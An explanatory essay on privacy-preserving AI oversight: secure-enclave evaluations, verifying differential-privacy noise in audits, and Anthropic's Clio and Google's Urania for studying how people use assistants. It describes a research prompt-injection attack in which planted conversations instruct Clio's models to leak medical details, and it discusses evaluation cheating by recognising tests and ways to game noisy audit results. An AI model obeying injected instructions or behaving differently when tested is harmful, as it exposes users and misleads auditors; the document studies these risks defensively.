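Evaluators, like model owners, have information they want to keep private. Bucknall and colleagues use four sets to define a mutual privacy problem. P_M is what the model owner wants to keep private, and R_E is what the evaluator needs from the owner. P_E is what the evaluator wants to keep private, and R_M is what the owner needs from the evaluator. The problem exists when P_M overlaps with R_E and P_E overlaps with R_M.

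Most evaluators reach a proprietary model through the company's own servers, where the company could record their test questions. If the questions end up in training data, later models may score well because they were trained on the test. Some companies offer not to retain data, but evaluators cannot confirm that they keep this promise. The makers of ARC-AGI, a reasoning benchmark, therefore tested OpenAI's o3 model on a "semi-private" set of questions and held back the fully private one. Test questions about weapons or hacking may also be dangerous in themselves.

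Audit methods can need protection as well. Volkswagen programmed cars to recognise the official emissions test from signs such as the position of the steering wheel, and to pollute less during it. An AI developer could cheat more easily, since it usually knows when a test is taking place and controls the system throughout.

One objection Bucknall and colleagues answer is that evaluators should work in the open so that others can judge the quality of their tests. They find this compelling, and suggest either an official body that accredits evaluators or secrecy only in proportion to how sensitive a test is. Accreditation mostly shifts the problem, because the public must then trust the accreditor, which is the recursive oversight problem again.

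The other objection is that companies know their models best and could help evaluators who shared their methods. Anthropic made this point after an early outside evaluation of one of its Claude models. Bucknall and colleagues reply that a company can share what it knows about its model without seeing the test. Evaluators may then waste time rediscovering what the company already knows, but Bucknall and colleagues think the evaluators' independence may be worth the lost time.

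### Two trials with secure enclaves

When both sides have secrets, neither can simply run the test on its own machines. In 2024 OpenMined, Anthropic and the UK AI Safety Institute, a government body that tests AI models, tried running it in a secure enclave. *Secure Enclaves for AI Evaluation*, by Trask, Yesilyurt and colleagues, describes a rehearsal with public stand-ins: GPT-2 replaced one of Anthropic's own models, and five rows of a biology dataset replaced the secret test questions. Both sides read and signed the code without seeing each other's real assets. The enclave attested to the software it was running, computed the result, sent it to the researcher who had started the job, and shut down. The session took 28 minutes, including 71 seconds of computation, and people spent the rest of the time reaching agreement.

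The output controls were code approval and a restriction on who received the result. The report describes no added noise, which would have been of little use with only five questions. One question could change the average by 0.2, so at ε = 1 the noise would have had a standard deviation of 0.28. The enclave provided input privacy and output verification, but output privacy depended on how well people had read the code. The evaluator could also see the model's whole architecture, which a company would normally want to hide.

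In January 2026, *Frontier AI Auditing* still judged that such methods needed to become much more efficient before they could work for frontier models. That August, Isaac, Messing and Lum, in *Piloting the world's first double-blind AI evaluations*, announced tests of a real proprietary model, Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite, on real confidential questions. The evaluators were AVERI, an independent auditing institute, and Singapore's AI Safety Institute. OpenMined's *PySyft used for first double-blind evaluation of a proprietary, frontier-class AI model* acknowledges that the 2024 trial had not reached this milestone. The model ran on a single graphics chip, so extending the method to the largest models remains a further step.

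The announcement states that Google cannot see the evaluator's prompts. *Double Blind Evals* (Trask, Messing and colleagues, 2026), the technical report, qualifies this claim. An enclave keeps data private unless the cloud provider and the chip manufacturer collude, but here the cloud provider was Google, whose model was being evaluated. Google's services also signed and verified the attestation. The design lets either side hide parts of its code, provided the hidden parts call only approved functions that cannot send data out. Google's software for running Gemini proved too hard to rewrite in that form, so nobody outside Google could inspect all of it. AVERI knew this and accepted the arrangement. The evaluators' prompts were much safer than in an ordinary test on a company's servers, but their safety still depended partly on trust in Google.

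AVERI's staff decrypted and read the model's full responses, which contain far more information than a ten-bit score. The technical report does not mention adding noise to them. Google probably conceded little, since it already let customers query the model, but the same arrangement would reveal much more about an unreleased model.

### Checking the noise

Bluemke and colleagues warn that input and output privacy can conflict with the recipient's need to verify a result. Noise added for privacy makes this worse, because a dishonest company can blame the noise for a false figure.

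Suppose a regulator allows a chatbot to give harmful advice to at most 10% of its users. The company checks 1,000 users, finds a rate of 13%, and publishes 9.8%. If it had promised an exact figure, a later inspection that found the 13% would prove that it lied. If it had promised to add Laplace noise at ε = 0.05, it could blame chance, because the noise would have a scale of two percentage points and would lower 13% to 10% or less about one time in nine. Instead of inventing a figure, the company could also redraw the noise until the result passes, which would take nine draws on average. A larger ε makes both kinds of cheating harder, and at ε = 1 the noise would practically never lower the rate by three points.

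The auditor has to be able to verify the noise without seeing it, because anyone who knows the noise can subtract it.

An enclave can compute the rate and draw the noise using code that both sides have approved, then attest that it ran that code. To stop the company from choosing noise that favors it, the code can derive the noise from two secret random numbers, one from each side. Neither side can then control the noise, and the auditor cannot work it out. The result should go to the auditor first. Otherwise, a company that hosts the enclave could see an unfavorable draw, switch the enclave off, blame a crash, and ask to start again.

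Even perfect noise does not ensure that the underlying data are genuine. A company could delete its worst conversations before the audit, or submit a safer model than the one it sells. Bucknall and colleagues suggest giving every model version an arbitrary identifier, which would let evaluators and customers check that they have the same model without learning how it works. Deleted logs are harder to detect, because the auditor would need some record of them from before the company knew what the audit would cover. In OpenMined's simplest setup, which the Christchurch Call project used, the auditor has to trust that the logs are complete and that the model is the one the company sells.

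## Studying how people use AI assistants

Tests before release can only find the problems in an AI model that testers think to look for. Learning what people actually do with an AI assistant requires studying their conversations, which may contain medical histories, legal troubles and company secrets. The companies that hold these conversations also have a commercial reason to keep them private, since competitors would like to know what customers do with a product. According to Anthropic (2026), this leaves outside researchers to rely on the companies' own analyses, which often answer the companies' questions rather than the researchers', or to study public collections of chats, which skew towards casual use.

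Studying how people use AI assistants is an aggregation flow, because overseers mostly need patterns across many conversations. Anthropic has built a system that releases such patterns with heuristic protections, and Google has built one that uses differential privacy.

### Clio

*Clio* (Tamkin, McCain and colleagues, 2024) introduced a system that uses Anthropic's Claude models to describe conversations in bulk. Anthropic has since renamed the system Anthropic Insights.

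A small model first reads each conversation and answers a question about it, such as what the user wanted, under instructions to leave out private details. Clio turns each answer into an embedding, a list of numbers that is close to the lists for answers with similar meanings. The k-means algorithm then groups the embeddings into clusters, and Clio discards any cluster with too few conversations or too few separate accounts. For each remaining cluster, a larger model reads a sample of the answers and writes a title and a short description, again leaving out private details. Finally, a model rates the privacy of each description from 1 (identifies an individual) to 5 (identifies nobody), and Clio removes those that score below 3.

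Tamkin and colleagues explain that they did not use differential privacy because it is difficult to apply to "rich textual descriptions". A curator can add Laplace noise to a count but has no obvious way to add it to a sentence. They instead relied on several layers of privacy protection, so that one might catch private information that another missed.

They tested the layers by running the auditor on a sample of 5,000 conversations. About 10% of the raw conversations contained private information, as did about 1.5% of the first model's answers, but no cluster description scored 3 or below. They defined private information broadly, including details that could identify a small business or village. The auditor classified 98% of 1,237 test descriptions correctly. These are good results for ordinary conversations, but they are little evidence of what happens when somebody tries to expose a particular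 user.

In *CanaryBench*, Mehta (2026) tested two simple safeguards, a minimum cluster size and automatic redaction, on a different system. Mehta planted unique strings, such as invented email addresses, in 3,000 synthetic conversations. When the cluster summaries quoted from conversations, they leaked planted strings in 50 of the 52 clusters that contained any. With a minimum cluster size of 25 and redaction, nothing leaked. Redaction probably prevented most of the leaks, because all 32 clusters large enough to publish contained planted strings, and only two clusters with planted strings had not leaked in the first run. But Mehta's redaction software had patterns for the planted strings, whereas a real system has to recognise private details that nobody has described to it in advance.

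### The 2026 research pilot

In 2026 Anthropic let three outside groups design studies using Clio. A Stanford team studied how people divide work with Claude, an Oxford team studied how people feel while using it, and METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, studied how much time coding agents save. Each study covered about 250,000 conversations from April and May.

Anthropic's *Appendix to "Enabling independent research on how people use Claude"* (2026) describes the procedure. The researchers wrote questions for Claude to answer about each conversation, some open-ended and some with a fixed set of answers. They tested the questions on WildChat, a public collection of chats, and Anthropic's legal and privacy teams reviewed the final versions. Anthropic then ran the studies on its own servers and gave the researchers cluster descriptions and tallies, but no conversations. From these,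 the Stanford team found that people delegated consequential tasks, meaning work that affects others or is hard to undo, in over half of conversations.

Anthropic's staff read every cluster description before sharing it, and altered or removed between 1.8% and 3.3% of the clusters in each study. They shared most of the clusters that revealed misuse of Claude, but held back descriptions of how users had bypassed its safeguards. The contracts let Anthropic review the work only for user privacy, information that could help people break its rules, its own confidential information, and accuracy. This right of review was narrower than the veto companies had in OpenMined's audits, though Anthropic still made the final decision on what to share.

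The privacy protections also made the findings harder to check. Because nobody compared the answers with the conversations, a badly worded question could produce a false result without anyone noticing. Anthropic warns that if a question asks Claude to name a problem in every conversation, Claude will find one. Anthropic withheld all the answers to one of Oxford's questions because it suspected the wording had produced misleading clusters.

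Before publishing the clusters, Anthropic gave them to privacy specialists at Imperial College London, who had two weeks to try to identify users. They did not identify anyone, but they linked one cluster to a popular open-source project. Anthropic considered this not to be a privacy violation, since many unrelated people use the project. It nevertheless plans to raise the minimum cluster size substantially.

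Anthropic's list of threats also includes a leak much like the one that exposed the salary of the person who left. Suppose Anthropic reports that 70% of a cluster of 100 conversations show low frustration and 29% show medium frustration, but suppresses the figure for high frustration. A reader can still work out that the one remaining conversation shows high frustration. Anthropic treats this as a harm only if it reveals something about an identifiable person or organisation.

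The Imperial team worked from finished results, so they could not test the effect of planting conversations before a study began. Anthropic judged such an attack possible but "far out of proportion to the reward". The attacker would not know the researchers' questions or the dates of the sample. The planted conversations would also have to end up in the random sample, form a large enough cluster and get past automated and human review.

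### An attack with planted conversations

Annamalai, De Cristofaro and Kairouz (2026), in *CLIOPATRA*, tried this attack on their own copy of Clio. They generated 100 synthetic medical chats, each mentioning a patient's age, gender, symptoms and a disease from their medical history. In each run they mixed one of these chats with 1,000 real chats from WildChat. The attacker knew the patient's age, gender and one symptom, and wanted to learn the disease.

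The attacker planted chats that resembled the target's, so that Clio would put them in the same cluster. These chats also contained instructions meant to make Clio's models include medical details in the summary. This technique, called prompt injection, works because language models tend to follow instructions in text they should only analyse.

Claude Sonnet 4.5 guessed the disease correctly for 22% of targets from the known facts alone. An attacker who also searched Clio's summaries was right for 34% of targets when Clio ran on Claude models and 71% when it ran on Qwen, a family of open-weight models. Having a language model read the summaries raised these figures to 39% and 81%.

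These rates include lucky guesses, because the attacker guessed whenever the summaries revealed nothing. In another test, the attacker answered only when a summary matched the target. It answered for 17% of targets with Claude, always correctly, and for 65% with Qwen, with 98% of those answers correct.

The attack succeeded less often in larger samples. With Claude models and an attacker who knew five symptoms, the share of targets exposed fell from 26% among 1,000 chats to 8% among 10,000 and 2% among 100,000. In the largest sample, only two of the 100 targets were exposed, but the attacker was still right about both.

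A real attack would be harder, because the experiment always included the target's chat in the sample. If Anthropic drew 250,000 conversations from 100 million, each would have a 1 in 400 chance of selection, and an attacker who needed 49 planted chats in the sample would have to submit about 20,000. Automated accounts could do this, but most attempts against a chosen person would fail because the target's chat would not be in the sample.

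Clio's auditor flagged none of the 163 summaries from which the attacker had confidently extracted a disease, and it gave more than half of them the top score, partly because age and gender are common information. This was reasonable on its own terms, since a summary about a 47-year-old man with a history of lung cancer could describe thousands of people. But an attacker who already has a particular man in mind only needs to learn the disease. The auditor could not take account of what a reader already knew, much like someone inspecting Netflix's film ratings without knowing about IMDb.

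Annamalai and colleagues reported the problem to Anthropic. By their account, the company commented on how feasible the attack was, acknowledged the overall risk, and described measures it was exploring, including better filtering and restricted access to Clio. The researchers doubt these measures will be enough without a formal guarantee.

They also dispute the threat assessment Anthropic published with the pilot. An outside researcher, or an acquaintance of one, could know a study's design and plant conversations to suit it. Anthropic had considered a malicious researcher and an outsider who plants conversations, but not the two working together. This is a gap in the assessment, but finding it doesn't establish how likely such an attack is. Kairouz also helped design Google's rival system, Urania, so the critics have some stake in the dispute.

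### Urania

Liu, Cohen and colleagues (2025), in *URANIA*, produce the same kind of report with a differential privacy guarantee. As in Clio, a model summarises each conversation and the system turns the summary into an embedding. Urania then adds noise at three points:

1. A private version of k-means adds noise when it chooses the centres of the clusters, so that one conversation has little influence on them. This uses ε_c of the privacy budget, plus a small δ. Urania assigns each conversation to the nearest centre but never releases the assignments.
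2. Urania adds noise to the size of each cluster and drops those that fall below a threshold. This uses ε_size.
3. For a sample of conversations in each remaining cluster, a model picks up to five keywords from a fixed list of about 200. Urania adds noise to the keyword counts and keeps the most frequent. This uses ε_hist. One conversation can change five counts by one each, so the noise has scale 5/ε_hist.

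Finally, a model writes a summary from the chosen keywords alone. Because it never sees the conversations, this is post-processing and uses none of the budget. The total is

ε = ε_c + ε_size + ε_hist

Each conversation belongs to only one cluster, so Urania counts ε_hist once rather than once per cluster, just as the clinic could publish a count for every age band without increasing its ε. Building the keyword list from the same private conversations does increase the total, by 1 in Liu and colleagues' main experiments. Their strictest setting therefore had a total ε of 2 + 1 + 1 + 1 = 5, and their loosest 10 + 1 + 5 + 1 = 17. Even the strictest setting gives weak protection in the worst case, because e^5 is about 148, so an observer who started with a 10% suspicion could reach 94%.

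Liu and colleagues compared Urania with a simplified version of Clio on a public set of chats. At the loosest privacy setting, Urania produced about 3,700 clusters and covered 72% of the topics in the simplified Clio's summaries. At the strictest, it produced about 300 clusters and covered 8%. Lowering the total ε from 17 to 14, the first step towards more privacy, reduced the number of summaries by only 11% but cut topic coverage to 46%. The noise may have removed whole types of conversation, though Liu and colleagues could not determine which.

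A language model asked to choose between the two systems' summaries preferred Urania's 62% to 70% of the time. This is weak evidence that Urania's summaries were good, because both systems averaged below 1.4 out of 5 when a model rated the summaries separately. In one example, a user asked whether the assistant spoke Russian. The simplified Clio put the conversation under "Russian Language Support and Communication", while Urania put it under "AI-Powered Applications and Open Source Technology".

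Larger samples make stricter privacy settings practical. *How are viral trends different from educational and commercial uses of LLM* (Tucker-Ray, Swanberg and colleagues, 2026) uses Urania to study 2.1 million conversations in which people created or edited images with Google's Gemini. It reports a total ε of at most 0.04 for all its aggregate statistics, which limits the change in any probability to about 4%. The roughly 800 clusters averaged more than 2,000 conversations each, so even fairly large noise would not change the results much.

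### Why planted records do not weaken the guarantee

The definition of differential privacy covers every pair of neighbouring datasets, regardless of who wrote the records. Its privacy bound therefore still applies if an attacker has written every conversation except the target's.

If Clio requires at least 50 conversations per cluster and an attacker plants 49, the cluster appears only if the target's chat joins it. Its appearance therefore confirms that the chat is there, whatever the summary contains. An exact threshold, like rounding, has no finite ε. Urania applies its threshold to a noisy count. At ε_size = 1, it would keep the cluster about 73% of the time with the target's chat and 27% without it, a ratio of e, so the attacker would learn something but couldn't be sure the chat was there.

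Prompt injection doesn't break the guarantee either. A model chooses keywords for each conversation separately, so instructions planted in one conversation cannot affect the keywords chosen for the target's conversation. The model that writes the summaries receives only words from the fixed list, so it has no private text to reveal, even if it writes a bad summary.

Annamalai and colleagues also ran their attack on a simplified Urania. At ε = 25, the share of the attacker's confident answers that were correct fell from 100% to between 15% and 51%, depending on the model. At ε = 50, it was between 58% and 100%. The formal bound at ε = 25 is almost meaningless, since e^25 is about 72 billion, so the noise protected users much better than the theorem guaranteed. At ε = 50, the noise sometimes failed completely, even though the system satisfied the definition of differential privacy.

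### Frequent users and company secrets

Urania's unit of privacy is one conversation, so at a total ε of 5, someone with ten conversations in the dataset has a weaker guarantee of ε = 50. The Gemini study's ε is much smaller and would rise to only 1.2 for someone with thirty conversations.

*Differentially Private Semantic Plans for Aggregate Insight Generation* (Razeghi, 2026) proposes a system that can protect all of a user's records together. It adds up each user's contributions to a list of topics, caps that total and adds noise. But the topics must come from public or separate data, so the system cannot discover uses that nobody thought to list. Finding such uses was one of Clio's main purposes.

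The company keeps the original conversations under all these systems, and none of them protects the company's commercial secrets. Tamkin and colleagues acknowledge that publishing the most common uses of Claude could help Anthropic's competitors. Web and mobile app development accounted for over 10% of a million conversations, and adding enough noise to hide that would keep the study from being useful.

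### Trends and single cases

If removing one conversation barely changes a result, no one can reliably tell from the result whether that conversation was included. This protects someone who asks about an illness, but it also hides someone planning an attack.

Under differential privacy with ε = 1, a regulator could not reliably detect a single conversation containing plans for a chemical weapon. An alarm that goes off 1% of the time when there is no such conversation can go off at most 2.7% of the time when there is exactly one. A better detector would not help, because the bound applies to every possible procedure. A thousand such conversations could still show up clearly as a trend. *SHIP* (2026), a newer differentially private system, is accordingly intended for aggregate analysis rather than for identifying individual users.

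Clio's minimum cluster size creates a similar blind spot, and Tamkin and colleagues say that Clio is not useful for finding a single example of extreme misuse. Even when looking for coordinated abuse, Anthropic's safety team runs Clio without the size thresholds or the privacy auditor, and can link the results to individual accounts. The team used this setup to find a network of accounts using Claude to generate keywords for search-engine spam, although no single conversation broke the rules.

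Finding a single dangerous user requires a flow that examines conversations individually, such as a classifier that flags them for review. Anthropic already uses classifiers of this kind, and a small number of authorised staff can read the flagged conversations. Adding noise to the output would defeat the purpose, because the output has to identify someone. Flow governance therefore has to protect users flagged by mistake, by limiting who may read the conversation and requiring someone to check it before Anthropic acts against the account.
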